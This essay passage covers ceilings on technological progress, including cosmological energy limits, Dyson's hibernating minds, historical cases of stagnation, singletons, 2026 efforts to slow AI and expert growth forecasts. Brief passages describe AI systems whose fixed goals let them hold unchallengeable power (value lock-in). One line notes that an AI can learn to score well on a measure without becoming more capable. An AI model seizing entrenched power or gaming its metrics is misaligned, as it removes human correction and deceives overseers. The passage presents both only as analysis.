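Even the third row relies on the generous assumption that all the researchers share one stock of knowledge. A discovery made on one side of the galaxy would take up to 100,000 years to reach the other, by which time researchers there might have made it themselves. The result also depends on β. If β stayed below 1, the equation would produce explosive growth even without expansion.

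Cubic growth can't continue forever either, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, may be a cosmological constant, with a density that never changes. The cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman examine this case in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. A signal sent today could never reach anything now more than about 18 billion light-years away. In about 150 billion years, the expansion would stretch light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies more than 5,000-fold, and after roughly two trillion years nobody here could detect that light. The energy available to any civilisation would be finite.

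If total energy is finite, so is the total computation available for ordinary research, which would give technology a ceiling. With λ = 1 and β = 3, integrating the same equation gives:

(A_max/A_0)² = 1 + 2g_0 × (all future computing / this year's computing)

Krauss and Starkman calculate that the energy within reach could support beings with a metabolism like ours for more than 10^50 years. If that energy kept computing capacity constant for that long, and technology began by growing at 1 per cent a year, technology could reach at most about 10^24 times its present level. This figure depends on the stated assumptions, and β may be very different by then. But the calculation suggests that a civilisation would probably reach some other limit before running out of energy.

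### Thinking forever on finite energy

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that even a finite supply of energy could support an infinite amount of thought. The universe cools as it expands, and processing each bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures. If the energy needed per bit falls fast enough, the total amount of thinking can grow without limit while the total energy used stays finite.

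Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure rather than its material, so engineers could rebuild it to run at any temperature. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast and each thought would take half the energy, so its power use would fall to a quarter. But the maximum rate at which it could radiate waste heat would fall to an eighth, because that rate varies with the cube of the temperature. Below a certain temperature, a mind that never stopped thinking would overheat.

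Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping while its heat escaped. In his example, the mind's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is time.

- The amount of thinking per year depends on temperature multiplied by the fraction of time awake, so it falls as t^(−3/4). The total grows as t^(1/4), without limit.
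- Energy use per year depends on the square of temperature multiplied by the fraction of time awake, so it falls as t^(−9/8). The total is finite.

Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about 6×10^30 joules. The Sun emits that much energy in a little over four hours, although Dyson gave the figure as eight. Life would slow down so much that doubling the total amount of thinking would take 16 times as long.

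A mind that thought forever with a fixed memory would eventually have to erase old knowledge to make room for new, and it might make the same discoveries again and again. Dyson found this unsatisfactory. The number of atoms available limits the size of a digital memory, so he proposed an analog one. For example, a civilisation could store information in the angle between two stars, which it could measure to more decimal places as the universe expanded. The memory's capacity would grow with the logarithm of time. Permanent knowledge could then increase forever, but each equal addition would take longer than the last by a constant factor, such as ten.

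Krauss and Starkman's most serious objection comes from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which physicists discovered almost twenty years after Dyson's paper. In a universe with a cosmological constant, faint radiation from the horizon keeps everything above a minimum temperature, which *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) puts at about 10^−29 degrees above absolute zero. The radiation left over from the Big Bang would cool to about this level within roughly 1.1 trillion years, according to *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, though other sources of radiation would keep the universe above its minimum temperature for much longer. Once cooling stops, erasing a bit takes a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy can erase only a finite number of bits.

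*Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* estimates that a civilisation could gather at most 1/64 of the energy now within the horizon. Dividing that by the energy needed per bit at the minimum temperature gives roughly 10^120 bits, if the civilisation could use every kind of matter, including dark matter.

Krauss and Starkman argue that Dyson's plan would fail even without a minimum temperature. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while everyone is asleep. They also argue that a finite system has only a finite number of distinct states, separated by gaps in energy. Once the system is cold enough, it can no longer move between them, so it stops computing. A computer that never erased anything could avoid using the energy that computation normally requires, but with a finite memory it would only rearrange the same data forever.

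In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson replied that Krauss and Starkman are right if life is digital, but that he is right if it is analog. His example is the Black Cloud from a novel by Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that communicate by electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools, it expands and more states become available to each grain, so the cloud never reaches the energy gap that would stop a digital machine.

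The reply answers the argument about states, but not the one about temperature. With a cosmological constant, the cloud could neither cool below the minimum nor expand past the horizon. *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* proposes another way to process information forever, by exploiting temperature differences that arise if space expands at slightly different rates in different directions. But it doesn't show how this could work with a cosmological constant. On current evidence, Krauss and Starkman therefore have the stronger case.

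Their conclusion could change if dark energy faded. If it faded slowly, expansion would still accelerate and the reachable region would remain finite. If it faded quickly enough, an infinite amount of energy might eventually come within the horizon, though Krauss and Starkman argue that no civilisation could collect more than a finite amount. They leave open more speculative possibilities, such as creating new universes and sending information into them.

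### Limits on intelligence itself

A civilisation might stop improving its AI long before it ran short of energy. Ord lists several ceilings that could end an intelligence explosion. Some are specific to a particular way of building AI. The training data may lack information about some subjects, the best possible neural network may be much less capable than another kind of program, and the best silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows.

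A higher ceiling on intelligence depends on resources. If a mind that used a whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that used a single star, reaching the galaxy-sized mind's level would take a very long time, however good the software was. The highest ceiling applies even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, which would still have to learn about the world from experiments and could lose a game that started from a hopeless position.

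*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a mathematical version of this highest ceiling, an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No other agent can do better on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks are given more weight. No computer could run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it.

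Genewein and colleagues write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". One reason is that many experiments take a fixed amount of time. If researchers can't simulate human ageing accurately, they need decades to find out whether a treatment given at 40 still works at 80. More intelligent researchers could choose better treatments to test and look for early signs of success, but some uncertainty would remain until the patients were old.

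Chaos limits prediction. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a million times as precisely would then extend the forecast by only 40 days, because a million is about 20 doublings. A superintelligence might control some chaotic systems with small, frequent corrections even if it couldn't predict them far ahead, but it would have to act on those systems as well as understand them.

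Some problems, such as finding the best recipe, also seem to require too much computation because each extra element doubles the number of steps. Such limits often apply only to the hardest cases, and approximate answers may be good enough in practice. Some may not exist. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems need exponentially many steps. Proven limits, such as Gödel's theorem, are more secure than limits that rest on an assumption.

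These general limits rarely settle what technology could achieve in a particular case. Genewein and colleagues point out that these limits don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Curing ageing doesn't require predicting every molecule in the body perfectly, just as engineers can build a safe bridge without predicting every gust of wind.

### Technological maturity

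The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Different fields would approach their limits at different times. Electric motors are already close to theirs, while computing and agriculture still have much room to improve.

Further research could achieve much more after a plateau today than after one at maturity. If progress stopped today, a later generation could restart it and make computers about 100,000 times as efficient as today's. At maturity, even a million times as many researchers would find hardly anything that made a practical difference.

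The two civilisations would also live very differently. Present human energy use averages a little over 2,000 watts per person. If eight billion people shared the Sun's whole output, each would have about 5×10^16 watts, about 2,500 times what all of humanity uses now. *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, an essay from Sandberg's work on the book, lists sustainable material wealth for ordinary people, well above the level of today's rich countries, as one of the things that appear physically possible. A mature civilisation could also keep exploring and settling other stars without better technology.

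A civilisation might never be sure that it was technologically mature, because no formula like the Carnot limit gives the best possible medicine or the best way to organise a company.

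## Historical cases: societies that stopped innovating, by choice or otherwise

Many societies have stopped improving their technology long before nearing any physical limit. According to Human Progress' *Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free*, the British historian Donald Cardwell found that nations have stayed highly inventive only for short periods. The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law. In a 1993 essay excerpted in SKMurphy's *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012), Mokyr gives a stronger version, that any society left on its own will be technologically creative only for a short time. Eventually, people who prefer the existing methods gain enough influence over laws and institutions to block new ones. Mokyr's examples include seventeenth-century Holland and early nineteenth-century Britain, which both led the world in technology and then became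 followers.

A country can lose its technological lead and still innovate. Britain's technology kept improving after other countries overtook it, and the world's technology advanced faster than before. Even if Cardwell's law holds for every nation, the world could keep innovating as long as new leaders replaced old ones.

### Who blocks new technology

A new technique often helps millions of consumers a little and hurts a few producers a lot. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) argues that this gives the losers an advantage in politics, especially if they live close together and already have a guild or union. They usually can't win in the market, so they turn to laws, licences, strikes or violence.

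England outlawed the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth, in 1551 and didn't repeal the law until 1809. In the 1460s, scribes' guilds tried and failed to stop the printing press. Printers later formed their own guilds, and in 1772 the master printers of Basel stopped Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press with metal parts.

Opponents of new machines often lose. British handloom weavers rioted in the 1820s without slowing the spread of the power loom. Mokyr thinks governments often decide the outcome, and that the British government consistently sided with innovators during the Industrial Revolution. Resistance grew after 1850, and he believes it contributed to Britain's loss of leadership, but says it would be an exaggeration to call it the main cause.

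If machines did all the work, no weaver would lose a livelihood to a better loom. But the owners of existing factories and designs would still lose money, and they might have more political influence than the weavers did.

### Bursts of growth and Song China

The sociologist Jack Goldstone uses the word "efflorescence" for a period in which population, living standards, cities and technology advance together. *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (Goldstone, 2002) finds such periods in medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China, among other places. Growth before the Industrial Revolution was therefore not always slow, but it did not last.

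Song China (960–1279) is probably the best-known case. Its people used gunpowder weapons, the magnetic compass, movable type and paper money. Edwards (2013), in *Economic Revolution*, claims that an economic revolution began there nearly a thousand years before England's, but that it was not based on science and raised income per person only slowly.

Historians disagree about why China's progress slowed after the Song period. One explanation is conquest, since the Jurchen took northern China in 1127 and the Mongols had taken the rest by 1279. Joseph Needham, a historian of Chinese science, suggested another, that the scholar-officials who governed China stifled its merchants. But scholar-officials also governed during the Song period, so their presence alone can't explain the later slowdown.

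*Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (Mokyr, 2001) argues that before about 1750, bursts of invention faded because people knew too little about why their techniques worked. An ironmaker who didn't know why a recipe worked could improve it only by trial and error, and soon ran out of easy changes. Ships, firearms, pumps and textile machines each improved sharply and then levelled off. Progress continued after 1820 because people increasingly understood the chemistry and physics behind their techniques.

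Chinese innovation may not have stopped at all. Some historians believe that China was still ahead of Europe in 1500 and perhaps as late as 1750. If so, Europe's acceleration needs explaining more than any Chinese decline.

These explanations have different implications for the future. A scientific civilisation already knows why things work, but it could still be conquered or badly governed. We can't tell from Song China how much each cause mattered, because all of them were present at once.

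### Why rivalry might keep innovation alive

David Hume suggested in 1742 that learning benefits when a region is divided into small neighbouring states. *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (Mokyr, 2005) develops this idea for Europe. In Mokyr's view, no European state was unusually tolerant, but the authorities couldn't coordinate their intolerance. After a book by the philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius was burned in Paris in 1758, he went to England and then to Potsdam, and was back in favour in France by 1765. Division helped only because scholars across Europe read one another's work, since a new idea would have reached too few people if each state had been isolated.

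*Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (Mokyr, 1994) simulates economies in which groups that expect to lose from innovation try to suppress it through politics. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy always ends in permanent stagnation. When several economies compete, Cardwell's law no longer holds for the group, even if it holds for each member.

A simpler example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose an innovative country has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming stagnant. On its own, it would innovate for 100 years on average and then stop for good. Now suppose there are five such countries, and a stagnant one has a 5 per cent chance each year of reforming, as long as at least one rival is still innovating. It would then take about 33,000 years on average for all five to be stagnant at once.

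This assumes that the five countries fail independently. If a shared ideology also had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of stopping all of them together, the average would fall below 1,000 years. So MacAskill's concern about a single global culture is serious even in a world with many governments.

Political rivalry also has economic costs. In History News Network's *Why Did China Fall Behind Europe?*, the historian R. Bin Wong summarises a book he wrote with Jean-Laurent Rosenthal, which concludes that Europe succeeded "despite rather than because of political competition". In their account, war kept Europe poor for centuries, while peace gave China large markets. They think Europe's constant conflict did lead to its machine-based methods of production, but as an unintended side effect that brought benefits only after 1750. The Song period fits both views, since the dynasty's strong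 neighbours may have encouraged it to innovate, but two of them conquered it.

### How much a few cases can support

Suppose historians agreed on ten earlier bursts of innovation, and all ten had faded. If these were independent random cases, we could be 95 per cent confident that at least 74 per cent of such bursts fade. But they would not be independent or random, because neighbouring societies influence one another and historians choose their cases knowing how they ended. All ten would also come from before modern science, and the only burst based on modern science is still going after more than 200 years.

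There is even less evidence on world government, because no empire has ever ruled the world. The claim that unity leads to stagnation rests largely on comparing Europe with China, and the two differed in many other ways.

The gig mill alone is enough to show that institutions can hold back a useful machine for generations. But there are too few historical cases here to reliably estimate the probability that a future civilisation would stop innovating.

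### A single power over the whole world

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and have effective control over the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

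The case for expecting a singleton, a single agency that governs everyone, has two premises. The first is that technologies such as worldwide communication and advanced AI make it easier for one to arise. The second is that a singleton, once established, could stop any rival from emerging. If both are true, a singleton needs to arise only once to last. But this doesn't imply stagnation. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong notes that a singleton could allow very different kinds of organisation and solve coordination problems that separate states can't. It could, for example, fund research that took a thousand years.

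MacAskill's argument about value lock-in, from *What We Owe the Future*, explains how one set of values might last indefinitely:

- Engineers could store an AI system's goals exactly and copy them without error.
- Such a system would not grow old, so it would never have to hand power to successors with different views.
- AI could replace soldiers, police and officials, so rulers would no longer depend on people's cooperation.
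- No rival could overthrow the system.

Past dictatorships met none of these conditions for long. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, and nobody knows whether a system that keeps learning can also keep its goals fixed. Locking in values also need not stop technological progress, since a government that permanently valued discovery would keep funding research.

The economist Robin Hanson worries about decay instead. Large, complicated systems such as companies, empires and computer programs tend to become rigid with age. This usually does limited harm, because younger competitors replace them. A world government would have no competitors, so its decay could continue unchecked. Hanson also fears that it would forbid people to settle other stars, since distant colonies might escape its control.

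Mokyr's simulation of a single economy supports this argument, though both rest on the assumption that nothing inside the system can replace an outside rival. A world government could let regions, companies or AI designs compete, but it would then have to tolerate challengers strong enough to threaten powerful interests, possibly including its own. A government too rigid to innovate could also become too weak to stop a breakaway group, which might limit the decay.

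### Reasons to stop on purpose

A superintelligent civilisation might stop innovating because discoveries are dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If each discovery had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the civilisation, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 discoveries.

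Such a risk could still be worth taking at first. A discovery that permanently made life 1 per cent better would be worth a hundred times the expected loss. But if later discoveries each improved life by less than 0.01 per cent, the expected loss would exceed the gain, and it would be better to stop. Diminishing returns therefore strengthen the case for caution as technology advances, and a careful civilisation might stop somewhat short of technological maturity.

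It could also ban only the dangerous fields, but these are sometimes difficult to identify in advance. For example, the chemists who discovered nuclear fission in 1938 were not looking for a way to build bombs.

Satisfied wants seem a weaker reason for a society to stop innovating. Americans did far more research as they grew richer during the twentieth century. Even if nearly everyone lost interest, a few enthusiasts with superintelligent machines could continue, unless somebody stopped them. A machine with limited goals might stop, however. Better technology helps with almost any goal, but a singleton, meaning a dominant power with no rivals, would gain little from it after achieving its goals.

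A government might also restrict research to protect its values. It would have good reason to fear AI systems more intelligent than those in charge and methods of changing people's minds, but much less reason to fear better solar panels. The likely result is selective stagnation, in which engineering and medicine continue to improve but researchers' own abilities do not.

### Slowing AI development in 2026

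Anthropic's 2026 training delay is a small example of how hard it is to slow down among rivals. In November, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its own security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

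The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay's length. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the estimate slightly too low.

A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones, would have a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would postpone it by 37 days if it applied throughout. Researchers lose fairly little by waiting because they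 can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from simulations that nobody has tested.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports a slower pace but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China.

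*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill proposed in the US Congress by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

A ban in one country might move the research elsewhere, so the bill also commits the United States to seek international agreements. Countries might find it easier to coordinate than Europe's censors did, because a large data centre is much harder to hide or smuggle than a book. If a worldwide ban held permanently, people could go on innovating with weaker AI, but a shrinking population would again limit their progress.

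### Distance between settlements

Distance from other societies can help a halt in innovation last. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms and most foreign contact for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Mokyr lists Japan among the societies that seemed stable until technology changed elsewhere.

Orders sent between stars could take thousands of years to arrive, which would make them almost impossible to enforce. Suppose each settlement decided independently and had a 99 per cent chance of permanently stopping innovation. The chance that all of them stopped would be 37 per cent with 100 settlements and about one in 23,000 with 1,000.

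The calculation fails if copies of the same AI, with the same fixed goals, run every settlement, because they would all make the same choice without orders. A civilisation that wanted to stop everywhere would therefore have to fix those goals before the first ships left or, as Hanson fears, ban the ships from leaving.

One settlement that kept innovating could eventually put pressure on the others, as the industrial countries did on Japan. The pressure would depend on how far the others had advanced before they stopped. A society with muskets can't resist one with steam-powered warships, but a society that stopped just short of the limits of physics would have little to fear from a rival that had reached them. Competition is therefore more likely to end stagnation at a low level of technology than at a high one.

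## Expert judgement: what researchers and forecasters expect

No society has yet automated its research, so anyone planning for this must rely partly on expert judgement. Experts can consider evidence that is hard to put into an equation, such as how a laboratory works day to day or how slowly companies adopt new machines. Their forecasts for the next ten years vary widely, and few people have asked them what they expect over the next thousand years.

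### Interviews with AI researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. They had invited 182 people, and those with strong views on the subject may have been more willing to take part.

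Seventeen participants expected AI to progress gradually, first helping with programming, then handling parts of a research project, and eventually running whole projects. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Many participants therefore accepted the idea of a feedback loop but doubted its strength.

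Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new concepts could overcome. Some company researchers had seen earlier objections fail one after another, while academics remembered decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Both groups also have incentives to hold these views, because companies need to impress investors and academic reviewers reward criticism. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, so it is hard to tell whether company researchers are better informed or just more enthusiastic.

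Computing capacity came up as a constraint in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some participants saw computing capacity as an engineering problem, and others as a physical limit on explosive growth. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was judging ideas, since AI can already produce many. A PhD student added that a few research ideas matter far more than the rest, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data, not what is exceptional.

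Poor judgement would worsen the effects of a shortage of computing capacity. If a company can run 100 experiments a month, generating 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000 helps only if its researchers or its AI can pick out the most promising ones.

These opinions may have changed since 2025. One participant suggested watching for when AI makes researchers ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff now informally estimate that it makes them about twelve times as productive.

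### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions covered the US economy over the next 5 and 25 years (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run.

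The institute also asked what would happen to growth if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist expected in that scenario growth of 3.3 per cent a year by 2030 and 3.5 per cent by 2050, while AI experts expected 3.7 and 5.3 per cent. After 25 years, an economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year would be 2.4 times as large, and one growing at 5.3 per cent would be 3.6 times as large. Both groups were asked about the same AI systems, so they must disagree about how much improvements in AI raise output, as well as about how good AI will become.

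More recent surveys provide less information about the size of the effect. In October 2026, the Financial Times published the views of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to bring significant gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years, as 冷眸 (2026) reports in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*. That share doesn't show how fast the respondents expect those economies to grow.

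Economists who expect modest growth often point to earlier technologies. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect measured productivity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The article also lists shortages of energy and chips, trade conflict and ageing populations as constraints.

People inside the AI industry often expect much faster growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 per cent a year and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to prepare for the economy to double in a year at some point in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, both economists, believe an explosion in AI abilities has already begun but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the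 next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is more reasonable, which would make people about twice as rich in 15 years.

They argue that growth above 10 per cent requires five assumptions to hold together:

- automation spreads quickly through the whole economy;
- people keep spending on the things that machines produce;
- companies invest and find buyers for the extra output;
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much value;
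- automated research makes technology grow explosively.

If each assumption had an independent 60 per cent chance of holding, there would be only an 8 per cent chance that all five held. But they are not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would still win if growth reached 12 per cent, even though that would contradict their forecast.

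In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) show how much growth and employment depend on the pace of automation. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

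### Slow acceleration or an explosion by 2030

Charles Jones, who co-wrote those scenarios, expects growth to speed up gradually. He relies on his simulations with Christopher Tonetti and on the history of earlier inventions. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all transformed lives, and many such inventions also automated parts of research. Yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. Conversable Economist suggests that the country may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. This history is a good reason to doubt that one more important technology will change the growth rate, but a weaker one if AI can eventually do every research task, which no earlier invention could.

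Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation later than many people in the AI industry. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median date as 2040 and Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as around 20 per cent. In the discussion itself, Erdil gives 10 to 20 per cent over three years. The figure is low mainly because Erdil doubts that AI could improve itself very far with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. This is compatible with Erdil's earlier argument that growth could explode once machines replaced workers throughout the economy, because that process depends on building more machines.

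Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who took the other side, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. He thinks companies will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that AI's present weaknesses, such as the large amount of data it needs to learn, would then disappear fairly quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the project's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. The forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was progressing, but METR's figure for AI's share of that acceleration was a guess.

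The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions or developing new theories. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method improves a model and can usually test whether it does. Much progress may also come from persistently combining known ideas. Douglas believes, for example, that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models,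 two years earlier than they did.

Cindy Wu objected that the hardest part of recursive self-improvement is choosing what to measure, because an AI can learn to score well without becoming more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) proposes several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These tests are harder to cheat on than a fixed list of questions, but they don't measure everything people want from a researcher, such as judgement about which problems matter. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for improvements to existing AI methods than for research in general.

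### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months.

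| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
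| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4 per cent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect (most forecasters) | No large effect |

These errors are correlated. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected it to fade would have predicted too little progress on many questions at once. The record is therefore better evidence that people misjudged one trend than that they always underestimate AI.

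Some forecasters were about right on AI progress or expected it sooner than it came. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. But the same group underestimated AI on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

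Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people to answer each question with a range they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

The people who underestimated AI's abilities were mostly right about the economy. This fits Jones's view that weak links delay the effects, but it also fits what Patel or Kokotajlo would expect before AI research is fully automated, so the record so far doesn't show who is right.

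### From eighteen months to several centuries

Small disagreements about annual growth lead to very different long-run forecasts. Two people who expect the economy to grow by 2.5 and 3.5 per cent a year differ by only 1.5 per cent about its size after 18 months, so a forecaster could have an excellent short-term record with either number. After 500 years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 130.

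Most of Todd's more successful methods extended recent trends. This works well over 18 months because a trend usually lasts that long, but it can't show where the trend will end.

The causes of progress also change over longer periods. Over 18 months, AI progress depends mainly on chips, data and software. Over centuries, it could depend on population, wars and what governments allow. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives a reason to doubt that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting. The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up well, but most of those about politics and culture did not.

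AI may not solve the problem of forecasting the far future. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on more unusual ones. Forecasters improve by finding out where they were wrong, and nobody can score a forecast for the year 3000 until then.

Almost nobody has surveyed experts about the eventual ceiling on progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions extend only 25 years ahead, and the Financial Times' only ten. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Field and colleagues asked 14 main questions, none of them about where self-improvement would end, although one company researcher volunteered that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

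Researchers could still learn something by asking experts about limits in their own fields. Chip designers, for example, could estimate how much more efficient computers can become, and researchers could compare those estimates with the limit set by physics. The estimates would be easier to check than a predicted date for superintelligence, but they would cover only technologies that someone has already imagined.

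### Different speeds and the same limits

Energy and matter are limited however quickly a civilisation uses them, so exponential growth must end. People can agree on this and still disagree completely about the next ten years, because how fast growth speeds up depends on how much the next few doublings of research achieve. Even the feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo argue about "fizzles out" after many tenfold improvements, in Erdil's description.

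The table shows how long the economy would take, at each growth rate, to reach 3×10^70 times its present size, at which point Karnofsky argues that the galaxy would have too few atoms to support it. None of these forecasters predicts that growth will last that long.

| Growth per year | Who expects it, or under what conditions | Years to double | Years to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per cent | Median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey | 28 | 6,600 |
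| 3.5 per cent | Economists, if AI progresses rapidly | 20 | 4,700 |
| 5.3 per cent | AI experts, if AI progresses rapidly | 13 | 3,100 |
| 15 per cent | Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 5 | 1,200 |
| 30 per cent | Aschenbrenner | 2.6 | 620 |
| 100 per cent | Douglas | 1 | 230 |

The economy reaches the limit about 6,400 years earlier under the fastest forecast than under the slowest. Someone who expects explosive growth should therefore expect exponential growth to end sooner than someone who expects the economy to continue much as before.
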